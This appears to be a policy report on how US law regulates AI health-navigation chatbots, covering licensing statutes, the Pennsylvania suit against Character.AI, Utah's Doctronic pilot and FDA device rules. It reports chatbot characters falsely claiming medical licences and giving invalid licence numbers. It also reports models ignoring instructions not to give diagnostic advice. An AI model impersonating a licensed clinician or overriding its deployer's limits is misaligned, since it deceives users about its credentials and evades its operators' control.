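The Act also defines "diagnose" broadly. The term covers any attempt, by any method or device and whether free or paid, to establish whether someone has a physical or mental disorder. It expressly includes using a machine to make a diagnosis and telling the person a conclusion about their condition. A navigator that reads a woman's pulse and medical records, then tells her that her slow pulse is harmless, comes close to that description. The developer's statement that the product is "not for diagnosis" would be evidence of its purpose, but the definition depends on what the product does.

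The word "treat" is less clear. Telling someone to rest is treatment in the everyday sense, but so is much of the advice family members give each other. A prosecutor would have an easier case against software that set a dose or told a user to stop a prescribed drug.

The developer's best argument comes from the newer law, section 4999.9, which refers to "care, advice, reports, or assessments" offered through AI and forbids only the suggestion that a licensed person provides them. If the legislature had thought all such advice was already a crime, it would hardly have needed to regulate the wording. But section 4999.9 also preserves every other remedy the boards have, so the legislature may have addressed the misleading wording and left the courts to decide whether the advice itself is illegal.

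Since 2003, California has also let unlicensed herbalists and other alternative practitioners advise clients without breaking section 2052, provided they tell each client in writing that they are not licensed physicians and get a signed acknowledgement. The protection ends if the practitioner prescribes drugs, recommends stopping a prescribed drug, or wilfully diagnoses and treats someone in circumstances that create a risk of serious harm. A software developer could copy the disclosure but would find it much harder to stay within the last limit, because users ask about everything from sore throats to heart attacks.

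### Where general information ends

Licensing boards do not prosecute publishers of medical encyclopedias, because an encyclopedia describes diseases to the general public without diagnosing any particular reader. New York's highest court applied the same distinction to legal advice in 1967, after bar officials tried to stop the sale of Norman Dacey's *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of legal forms and instructions. The court ruled for Dacey because he had no personal relationship with any particular reader.

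Software weakens that ground because it responds to the individual. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that asked users questions and filled in legal documents, amounted to practising law without a licence. The Texas legislature quickly exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court then set the ruling aside. This is the closest American precedent for health navigators, and it offers support both for treating them as unlicensed practice and for exempting them if they carry a clear disclaimer.

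The more personal and directive an answer is, the less it resembles general information. "Some heart drugs slow the pulse" could appear in any book, but "Your pulse of 44 is nothing to worry about" depends on one woman's body. Connecting a navigator to watches and medical records makes the product useful, but it also tends to make the answers more personal and directive, which weakens the developer's claim to be a publisher.

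Texas's definition of practising medicine covers diagnosis or treatment by someone who publicly claims to be a physician or who charges for the service, directly or indirectly. The definition might therefore cover a subscription coach but not a free navigator. A court would have to decide whether advertising revenue counts as an indirect charge.

### Laws written for AI

State laws on health AI have concentrated on mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, though "ban" oversimplifies some of these laws. Nevada's applies to an AI system that its provider has specifically programmed to do a therapist's work, or presents as able to do it, so a general assistant that happens to discuss grief may fall outside it. Illinois goes further by prohibiting anyone from offering therapy to the public,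 including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists there may use AI for paperwork but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients.

| Law | Who is bound | What it forbids | Penalty | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 2052 | Any person, including a company | Diagnosing, treating or prescribing without a certificate | Fine up to $10,000, imprisonment, or both | Prosecutors; the Medical Board investigates |
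| California, section 4999.9 | Developers and deployers of AI | Restricted titles, and wording that implies a licensed human is advising | Court order, plus the penalties in existing title laws | The relevant licensing board |
| Illinois, 2025 therapy act | Individuals and companies | Offering therapy not conducted by a licensed professional | Up to $10,000 per violation | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation |
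| Nevada, AB 406 (2025) | AI providers | Claiming that AI can provide mental-health care, or programming it specifically to do so | Up to $15,000 per violation | Division of Public and Behavioral Health |
| Utah, HB 452 (2025) | Suppliers of mental-health chatbots | Hiding that the chatbot is AI; selling users' health data; undisclosed advertising | Up to $2,500 per violation | Division of Consumer Protection |
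| Texas, SB 1188 (2025) | Health-care practitioners | Using AI in diagnosis without reviewing its output and telling the patient | $5,000 to $250,000 per violation | Attorney general; licensing agencies |

Utah permits the mental-health chatbots that Illinois forbids, but requires them to follow disclosure and privacy rules. The Texas law applies to the practitioner, so it has little bearing on a navigator that no clinician supervises. The same is true of another Texas statute, in force since January 2026, which requires health-care providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

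None of the four AI laws outside California would have helped the woman with the slow pulse, because she complained of dizziness, the software was not presented as a therapist, and no clinician was involved. The older medical practice acts are still the main restraint in the United States on unlicensed advice about physical illness.

California has also considered a bill to stop AI from independently performing clinical functions that legally require a licence. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) was supporting it in August 2026. It mainly targeted health facilities, clinics and group practices, and would not have settled whether a consumer app that interprets a symptom is performing a clinical function.

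### Attempts at a federal override

No federal measure had displaced these state laws by the end of November 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the main attempts over the previous year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which was a statute. The order, issued in December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override conflicting state AI rules. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no such power.

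The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill preserves rules for companies that deploy AI and generally applicable law, which would presumably include a medical practice act. One of its sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive even in the three areas. If the bill passed, the therapy bans would be more vulnerable to preemption than the old licensing laws because they were written for AI, but they don't fall within the three areas.

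### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

The clearest test of an old licensing law against a chatbot comes from Pennsylvania, whose Department of State sued Character Technologies on May 1, 2026. The company's Character.AI platform lets users create and talk to fictional characters. The department's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) alleges that an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as a "Doctor of psychiatry". He told the character he felt sad, empty and tired, and it mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

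The state did not need a new law to sue. Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem*, a law firm's commentary, points out that the suit rests entirely on the decades-old Medical Practice Act, and that as of May no court had ruled on the allegations. The Act allows a court to stop unlicensed practice without proof of injury, so it is far easier to use than a negligence claim, which requires an injury. The state announced that it was seeking a preliminary injunction to stop the company's characters from posing as licensed professionals.

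In its defence, the company can point out that a user created Emilie, that the site presents its characters as fiction, and that federal law often protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The federal protection is weaker when the platform's own model writes the words. The complaint combines the false title with the offer of an assessment, so a ruling for the state might not settle whether offering the assessment without the title would have been illegal.

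White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, reported similar behaviour by other chatbots. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when a journalist prompted them. In some cases the journalist had written the description that produced the doctor, so the test shows that the sites lacked a safeguard but doesn't show how often users meet fake doctors by accident.

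Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12. Its notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), cites "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warns that the platform will close if no suitable buyer appears. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days later 40 attorneys general asked for protections for users in any sale, out of concern about private conversations with characters that presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors, among others. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits, but it does not generally stop a state from enforcing its regulatory laws, so Pennsylvania may still get a ruling if the company survives long enough.

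These characters all impersonated clinicians, but the large companies' navigators do not, so a state that wanted to act against one would have to rely on the advice itself. Private plaintiffs have already tried this. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* and Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* both describe suits that accuse OpenAI of unlicensed practice.

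### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah has taken the opposite course and allowed one company to do something that state rules reserve for licensed people. In January 2026 the state announced a 12-month pilot in which software from the startup Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions.

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to use "regulatory mitigation agreements" to adjust how existing rules apply to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period. The agency that regulates the industry must also agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which joined the contract. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance Models* explains that such agreements can include restitution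 for users, time to correct a violation and civil fines. The company therefore remains regulated, but under negotiated rules instead of the ordinary ones.

The software may only renew prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing pilot*, citing the agreement, gives the renewal periods as 30, 60 or 90 days. The permission covers about 190 common medicines, such as those for blood pressure, diabetes and thyroid disease. The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026). Doctronic said at the launch that it had bought malpractice insurance covering the AI system,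 which could compensate an injured patient but would not settle whose mistake caused the injury.

Utah could waive only its own rules, not the federal law that allows pharmacists to dispense prescription drugs only on the authority of a licensed practitioner. The pilot therefore depends on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That signal gives the company much less security than a statute would, because the agency can reverse its position.

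On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Pilot* (2026). Its main reason was that a licensed practitioner was still approving every renewal before the patient received it. According to News From The States, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers had found potential weaknesses when people deliberately tried to mislead the system.

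These early results are weak evidence of how the software would perform alone. If a doctor checks every renewal, that review may explain the absence of injuries. It would be more useful to know how often the doctors overruled the software and how many of those renewals would have been dangerous. At the launch, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's own figure that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. That figure came from urgent-care cases, whereas a renewal requires noticing that something has changed since the last prescription.

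In May the office considered whether to require that Doctronic have access to a patient's existing medical record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the advantages of access with the information doctors ordinarily have when they renew a drug, which is often incomplete too. That comparison is fair for a simple renewal, but less reassuring for a patient like the dizzy woman, who might not think to mention a new symptom that would be a reason not to renew the drug that slows her heart.

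The pilot is still the most developed American example of a state putting software under a professional regulator. It has a defined task, a human check and a body that can end the pilot. A general waiver for health navigators would be much harder to write, because users can ask them anything. Some scholars prefer a new type of licence for AI.

### The free-speech objection

A developer prosecuted for its software's advice would probably argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the advice as speech. States reply that licensing regulates professional conduct and affects speech only incidentally. Surgery is plainly conduct, but talking to someone about a symptom is harder to classify because the service consists entirely of speech.

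The Supreme Court has limited states' power to regulate what professionals say. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection, though it accepted that states may regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) concerned a Colorado law that forbids licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court held that the law, as applied to a counsellor who only talked to her clients, restricted speech based on viewpoint and had to meet a much stricter test than the lower courts had used. The decision addresses what a licensed counsellor may say but leaves open who needs a licence.

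Two appeals courts have reached different results in cases closer to that of a health navigator. Heather Del Castillo, a health coach in Florida, sold personal dietary advice without a dietitian's licence. The state fined her, and in 2022 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the licensing law as a regulation of conduct. Ronald Hines, a retired Texas veterinarian, advised pet owners by email and telephone without examining their animals, which Texas law forbade. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that the rule restricted his speech and that Texas had not justified the restriction, partly because the state had little evidence that his advice had harmed any animal.

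Hines held a licence and Del Castillo did not, which may explain part of the difference. The rulings still suggest that the same navigator could have a stronger constitutional defence in Texas than in Florida. They also make evidence of harm important. A state could defend its law by citing the human emergencies missed in the ChatGPT Health results, whereas Texas had almost no evidence of harm to pets.

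It is also uncertain whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a family's suit against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do. Developers can argue that they express themselves through how they train a model, and that users have a right to receive information regardless of its source. The second argument is stronger for health-navigation software, since many people use it because they cannot reach a doctor.

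The objection is weakest against title laws. The Constitution does not protect a false claim to hold a medical licence when a company uses it to attract customers, so section 4999.9 is probably safe. Regulating prescription renewals is also easy to defend, because a renewal, unlike an opinion, legally allows a pharmacist to dispense a drug. A ban on honest, personal advice from software that is clearly identified as software would be the hardest to defend. It would be better for a state to require a warning or a referral in dangerous cases than to ban the advice.

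## What must the maker of a medical device do?

The maker of a medical device must define what the product is for, show that it works for that purpose, and keep checking it for as long as people use it. The contraception app Natural Cycles, which Nag and Jain counted as the first approved health navigator, has been through this process. Regulators accepted the app knowing that about 7 in 100 users would become pregnant each year. The process would be harder for the maker of a conversational navigator, mainly because the maker cannot list in advance everything users will ask.

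### Purpose, risk class and risk analysis

A woman using the Natural Cycles app takes her temperature each morning and enters the dates of her periods. Her temperature rises by about half a degree Fahrenheit around ovulation, and the app uses this rise to estimate when she is fertile. It shows a green day when it calculates that she is not fertile, and a red day when she should use protection or abstain.

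The Swedish company behind the app applied to the FDA in September 2017 and received authorization on August 10, 2018. It first had to state the app's purpose, which determines what the maker has to prove and for which users. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN170052 · Natural Cycles Nordic AB*, the purpose is to let women aged 18 and over monitor their fertility to prevent or plan a pregnancy.

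US law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices, such as bandages, must meet only general rules, while class III devices, such as pacemakers, need the strongest evidence. The FDA put the contraceptive app Natural Cycles in class II, where a device must meet both the general rules and "special controls" for its type. No earlier device was similar enough, so the FDA used De Novo, its route for new types of low-to-moderate-risk device, and wrote the controls as part of its decision. In Europe the app was in class IIb, the same risk category as a condom, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *‘Misleading’ ad for contraceptive app banned by advertising watchdog*.

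The FDA identified one risk to health, unintended pregnancy. The company had to work out how its software could contribute to one, including through component failures and cyberattacks, and show how it controlled each hazard. Under the special controls, the maker of any contraception app must:

- test how well the app prevents pregnancy in the people it is meant for;
- show that users can tell from the instructions alone whether the app suits them and how to use it;
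- test the software, analyse its hazards, describe the algorithm and manage security weaknesses;
- give users warnings, instructions and the study results, including a comparison with other contraceptives.

The company also needs a quality system, which is a set of written procedures for designing the product, approving changes, investigating faults and correcting their causes. An inspector can use the system's records to check who approved a change and on what evidence.

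### Evidence from ordinary use

For its clinical evidence, the company followed 15,570 women who used the app for contraception between September 2017 and April 2018. They used it for a combined 7,353 years, and 475 became pregnant, a rate of 6.5 pregnancies per 100 women per year of use (the Pearl Index). If every woman whose outcome was uncertain had also been pregnant, the rate would have been 7.9.

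| Measure | Pregnancies per 100 women per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Method failure | 0.6 | Unprotected sex on a day the app wrongly showed as green |
| Perfect use | 1.0 | Method failures, plus failures of the protection used on red days |
| Typical use | 6.5 | All pregnancies, including those after unprotected sex on red days |

In its public announcement, the FDA (2018) gave a perfect-use rate of 1.8, not 1.0, but the same typical-use rate.

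Days wrongly marked green therefore account for only about one in 11 of the pregnancies. A test of the algorithm alone would have missed the rest, just as tests of chatbots alone missed most of what went wrong in the Oxford experiment. The FDA counted these failures even though many resulted from what users did.

The company also checked whether users understood the colours. Of those who reported using no protection on red days, only 2% said they had not known red meant fertile. This is reassuring, but 85% of users had a university degree, so the result may not hold for people who find instructions harder to follow.

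In the study, women who had recently stopped hormonal contraception had a typical-use pregnancy rate of 8.6, compared with 5.0 for those who had not used it in the previous year. The company must therefore warn users of this higher risk in the labelling. It must also warn that the app may be unsuitable for women if pregnancy would seriously endanger their health.

### The Swedish inquiry and the British advertisement

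Natural Cycles was already on sale in Europe, where a private certification body in Germany had reviewed it. Between September and December 2017, 37 of 668 women seeking abortions at a large Stockholm hospital had been relying on the app, according to Digital Health's *Swedish authorities complete assessment of Natural Cycles app* (2018). No one could tell from that number whether the app was failing more often than expected, because a failure rate also depends on how many women use the app without becoming pregnant.

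The Swedish Medical Products Agency had the power to get the missing figures, and it required the company to report active users and unwanted pregnancies every month. According to the agency's *The assessment of Natural Cycles is completed*, the company reported 676 unwanted pregnancies in Sweden from January to June 2018. Each month's rate was between 6.6 and 6.9 per 100 women per year, in line with the 6.9 in the evidence used for certification. The agency asked the company to state the risk more clearly in the app and its instructions, and closed the inquiry in September after the company did so. The company supplied the pregnancy counts, so the check was not fully independent.

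In July 2017, a Facebook advertisement for the app called it a "highly accurate contraceptive app" and a clinically tested alternative to birth control. The company cited 99% effectiveness under perfect use and 93% under typical use. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which oversees British advertising, assessed the advertisement based on typical use because women had used the app exactly as instructed in only 9.6% of the cycles studied. In August 2018 it ruled the advertisement misleading because the app was much less reliable than methods such as implants.

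Regulators found unclear warnings and an exaggerated claim, but they did not treat the failure rate as a defect. The company had disclosed the rate, and the ASA considered it comparable to that of barrier methods such as condoms. Health navigators have no accepted failure rate. To set one, a regulator would have to decide how many unnecessary hospital visits are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency.

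### Changes, incidents and recalls

A maker has to control changes to its device after authorization. The FDA (2026) cleared an updated Natural Cycles on July 17 through its 510(k) route, in which a company shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker compared the update with the version cleared in 2023.

The update added a machine-learning model, which the company built with data from more than 900,000 users. The model is "locked", meaning it always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. The company ran the old and new algorithms on stored data it had kept out of training. In 102,107 cycles, hormone tests gave an independent date for ovulation. The old algorithm correctly marked 99.26% of fertile days red, and the new one 99.42%.

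The company had set the acceptable loss of accuracy in advance at 0.2 percentage points, which would give a user at most one extra wrong green day in about six years. This safety test is precise, but it measured wrong green days, not new pregnancies. Also, 80% of the users in the test data had not reported their ethnicity, which limits any comparison between ethnic groups.

The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan, which lets the company accept temperature readings from new wearables without another application if each device passes agreed tests. Any change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs new clearance.

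If a maker learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, it normally has 30 days to report this to the FDA. It must also report certain malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. The maker may have to recall a dangerous product, which for software often means correcting the program on users' phones. According to the 2026 clearance documents, the version cleared in 2023 had not had a design-related recall.

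Natural Cycles is still on sale and expanding. In August 2026 it began a partnership with the wearable company Whoop (TechRadar, *Just like the Oura Ring, Whoop has partnered up*). In November it announced a screenless wristband for the US market, with a new $149 annual plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *Natural Cycles NC Band 2 takes on the Fitbit Air*). It also launched a smart ring outside the United States (Cooper, 2026, *Natural Cycles updates its cycle-tracking wearable*). The FDA-cleared app includes pregnancy, postpartum and perimenopause modes that its maker classes as general wellness functions, so a single app can be partly a regulated device.

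### The dizzy woman's navigator as a device

If the navigator that told the woman with the slow pulse to rest had been a regulated device, its developer would have had work to do at each stage.

| Stage | What the developer would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Specify whether the software may judge the urgency of new symptoms in people who take heart drugs |
| Risk class | Meet requirements that reflect how badly a wrong answer could injure someone |
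| Risk analysis | List an incomplete medication record as a hazard and control it, for example by always asking about medicines |
| Quality system | Record who approved that control, who tested it and which model version was running |
| Evidence | Measure how often the software under-triages people with dizziness and a slow pulse, including people with outdated records |
| Labelling | Tell users that the software cannot judge a slow pulse without knowing their medicines |
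| Control of changes | Repeat the relevant tests before replacing the model, its instructions or the data connector |
| Monitoring | Look for similar conversations and follow up complaints |
| Incident report | Investigate the fall once aware of it, and report it to the FDA if the advice may have contributed to a serious injury |
| Recall | Correct the software for all users, or switch off advice about slow pulses until it is safe |

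The risk analysis would have been the best chance to prevent her fall. Developers warn users that medication lists go out of date, so they know about the hazard. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, a maker should first try to design a hazard out and should rely on a warning only when no safer design is practicable. Having the software ask users about their medicines is a safer design, and it is practicable.

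The later stages would have protected other users only if the developer had learned of her fall. Swedish clinics could connect a pregnancy with Natural Cycles by asking which contraceptive the woman used, but an emergency doctor treating a fall has less reason to ask about a chatbot.

### Can a conversational system meet these duties?

Natural Cycles takes a few kinds of data and, for contraception, gives one of two answers, whereas a conversational navigator accepts any question in any wording. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion document for its advisers, warned that this flexibility can make it hard to define the limits of a device's intended use. Without those limits, the FDA may be unable to tell how risky the device is or which rules should apply.

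A developer could narrow the software's purpose, for example to new symptoms in adults who are not pregnant, and have it refer everyone else to a clinician. The software would then have to stay within that purpose, and telling the model to do so may not be enough. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested this by telling GPT-4 and Llama-3 that they were clinician support tools without FDA authorization and so must not give specific diagnoses or treatment instructions.

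Both models followed the rule in their final answers about preventive care. The researchers then asked each model five times about each of five emergencies, including sepsis and stroke. GPT-4 gave device-like advice in all 25 of its responses, and Llama-3 did so in 52% of its responses. Adding 48 examples from FDA guidance to the instructions did not change the overall rates.

The test was small and used models from 2024. The researchers based the label "device-like" on their reading of guidance on tools for clinicians, not on a legal finding about consumer products. Breaking the rule was sometimes safer, since advice to give naloxone for an opioid overdose counts as device-like but can save a life. Weissman and colleagues considered all the suggestions clinically appropriate, although their published examples include aspirin for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, which is not standard treatment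 for either. The study shows that a developer needs stronger limits than written instructions, such as a separate program that checks each answer.

Varying answers are easier to deal with, because device regulators already accept failure rates. If a developer runs one test case *n* times without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate for that case is below about 3/*n*. That means below 1% after 300 clean runs and below 0.1% after 3,000. Running software that many times costs little, but the result covers only one wording of one case, and the Oxford experiment showed that small changes in wording can reverse the advice. A developer would therefore need to test many wordings of each case and then test the software with real users.

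Frequent updates are a bigger problem. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, concludes that existing language models probably do not meet medical device rules, and notes that British and European regulators expect makers to validate each update and assess its risk. A change control plan could help if the developer and regulator agreed in advance on the tests a replacement model must pass. Natural Cycles can use such a plan for a new wearable because it only has to check the temperature readings and their effect on the fertile days it predicts. A new language model might pass every agreed test and still handle an untested symptom worse than the old model did.

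The developer may not even control when the model changes. The FDA noted in the same document that foundation models usually come from a different company and are generally not intended as medical devices. Natural Cycles also depends on other companies' products, but it can compare an Apple Watch's temperature readings with those from a thermometer. A company that rents a language model usually cannot inspect the model's training data or stop the supplier from withdrawing the model. To meet a device maker's duties, it would need a contract that requires the supplier to keep the model version fixed, give notice of changes and help investigate injuries. A developer that builds its own model, as OpenAI does, can make these arrangements internally.

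### The case for device approval

Stephen Gilbert of the Dresden University of Technology and four colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that medical chatbots need approval as devices. They reasoned that a language model becomes a medical device once it is used in medical decision-making, according to DiMe's summary, *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023). In a statement from TU Dresden (2023), Gilbert said that chatbots at the time fell short on bias control, explainability, oversight, validation and transparency. He wanted developers to design more accurate systems and prove to regulators that they were safe and effective.

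*Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) describes an Android app released without approval. The app, Health Tracker: BP Monitor, had an estimated five million downloads and offered an "AI Doctor" that ran on GPT-4 and presented itself as a medical specialist. When the researchers told it they had chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, it suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise. It did not mention a possible blood clot in the lung. Clots are a well-known risk of long flights, so a competent risk analysis should have covered this case.

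Freyer and colleagues found no evidence that European or US regulators had enforced existing device rules against such apps. They recommended a clearly defined purpose, technical limits on answers, suitable tests and monitoring after release. They also repeated an earlier recommendation that a health professional make the final decision, but that would remove much of the reason for using a consumer navigator. Gilbert disclosed that he has consulted for the symptom-checker company Ada Health and holds share options in it.

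Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) argued in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* that chatbots with therapy-like functions should face device regulation. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile said the same of ChatGPT Health in a May 2026 article for the Petrie-Flom Center, because its uses include diagnosing symptoms and referring people to care. Groups representing health-care providers told the FDA that developers should be responsible for the safety of generative AI devices because developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

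### Cost, delay and general-purpose tools

Critics reply that approval would raise costs, slow improvements and favour developers in countries with fewer rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports FDA oversight in principle, but warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

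The FDA took 324 days to reach its first decision on Natural Cycles, then 268 days to clear the version that works with the Oura ring, 114 days for the Apple Watch version and 24 days for an update in March 2025, according to Innolitics's database. A 324-day review of every new language model would be unworkable, since OpenAI went from a limited launch of its health product to a general US release in about six months. But the later Natural Cycles reviews suggest that most of the delay can come with the first authorization, especially if a change plan covers routine updates.

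Delay can also harm users by keeping a safer model off the market. A regulator could reduce this risk by letting developers make urgent safety corrections immediately and submit the full evidence afterwards.

Another objection is that a general assistant does not become a medical device just because people ask it about their health. The MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, took a similar view in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). It considered a general-purpose model unlikely to be a device if its developer made no medical claims, but likely to be one if the developer adapted it for medical use. The objection is strong for a chatbot that only answers occasional health questions, but much weaker for a product that imports medical records and advises people when to seek care. A test based mainly on claims also gives developers a reason to say less about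 medical uses while leaving the features unchanged.

Approval may also be weaker evidence that a device improves health than users assume. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* reports that only three of 1,357 AI devices on the FDA's list had been tested for whether they improved patients' health. The researchers blamed the practice of clearing products because they resemble earlier ones, which can carry gaps in evidence from one product to the next. A regulator could fill this gap for health navigators by requiring a trial of whether they bring people to care sooner.

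Device duties need not be equally strict for every function. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes extra monitoring only for AI devices with unpredictable outputs and a real potential to harm patients. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that it received hundreds. The FDA's proposed framework would rate a device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer are. Advice to a dizzy person with a slow pulse would rate high on consequences, and probably on independence too, because no clinician sees the answer before the person acts on it.

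## When does US device law cover a health navigator?

US device law can cover a health navigator when its developer intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and advice about a symptom often fits that description. In practice, the FDA has not treated general consumer chatbots as devices. The law applies to each function of a product separately, so the same navigator might coach sleep without FDA oversight but count as a medical device when it names a likely disease. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policies on wearable readings and on software for clinicians, but it did not exempt software that advises patients about disease.

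### Four questions for each function

A developer has to ask up to four questions about each thing its software does:

1. Does the function meet the legal definition of a device?
2. Has Congress excluded this type of software from the definition?
3. Is it a low-risk general wellness product?
4. If it is a device, has the FDA said that it will not enforce the rules?

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act's definition of a device covers a product whose maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of an app that turns on a phone's light. The app is not a device if its maker offers it for general use, but it can become one if the maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients.

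The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added five exclusions for software, now in section 360j(o) of title 21 of the U.S. Code.

| Excluded function | Main limit | Possible use in a navigator |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative support for a health-care facility | Covers office work, not care | Booking a clinic appointment |
| Encouraging a healthy lifestyle | Must be unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease | Suggesting a regular bedtime |
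| Electronic patient records | Needs certified software and records that clinicians created or reviewed; no medical analysis | Displaying a clinic's note |
| Displaying laboratory and device results, with general background | Must not interpret or analyse the results | Showing a potassium level and explaining what potassium does |
| Decision support for health professionals | Four conditions, including that the professional can check the reasoning | None when the user is a patient |

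When a product mixes excluded functions with device functions, the FDA may regulate only the device functions, but it may also assess how the excluded functions affect them. In the case of the woman whose medication list omitted her heart drug, the software that displayed the list might be excluded while the advice about her pulse was a device function. The FDA could then assess how errors in the list affect the advice.

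The FDA can also cancel the last three exclusions for a particular function if it finds that using the function would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. It must publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. It cannot do this for the lifestyle exclusion, which only Congress could withdraw.

The third and fourth questions concern FDA policy, which gives a developer less security than an exclusion in the statute. Guidance does not bind the FDA or the public, and the FDA can replace it. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the statute excludes pure wellness software, whereas wellness hardware depends on the FDA's decision not to enforce.

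### Why the exclusion for clinicians' software does not cover patients

Many hospital tools that suggest diagnoses or treatments escape device law through the fifth exclusion. They must meet all four of its conditions:

- The software does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
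- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A consumer navigator fails the third condition because its user is not a health professional. It fails the fourth for the same reason, and this condition explains why Congress limited the exclusion. A doctor can compare a recommendation with a guideline and reject it, but the dizzy woman could not have judged whether a slow pulse was harmless even if the software had shown her all its sources.

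The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One example is an app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose. Read literally, the statement is too broad, because failing to qualify for one exclusion does not make software a device. A recommendation to go to bed earlier, for example, is still lifestyle advice. The statement makes sense if it refers only to recommendations on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.

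A navigator that uses readings from a watch might also fail the first condition. The FDA treats a single blood-pressure result as medical information but repeated or continuous measurements as a pattern. For example, the agency considers software a device if it analyses hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings to warn a clinician that a patient is deteriorating. Device law might therefore still have covered the navigator even if it had advised the woman's doctor instead of her.

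### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced its 2019 policy on general wellness products on January 6, keeps the old two-part test. A product must have only wellness uses and pose a low risk to safety. Wellness uses include general fitness, sleep and stress management. A product may also promote healthy habits that are widely accepted as helping people reduce their risk of a chronic disease or live well with one.

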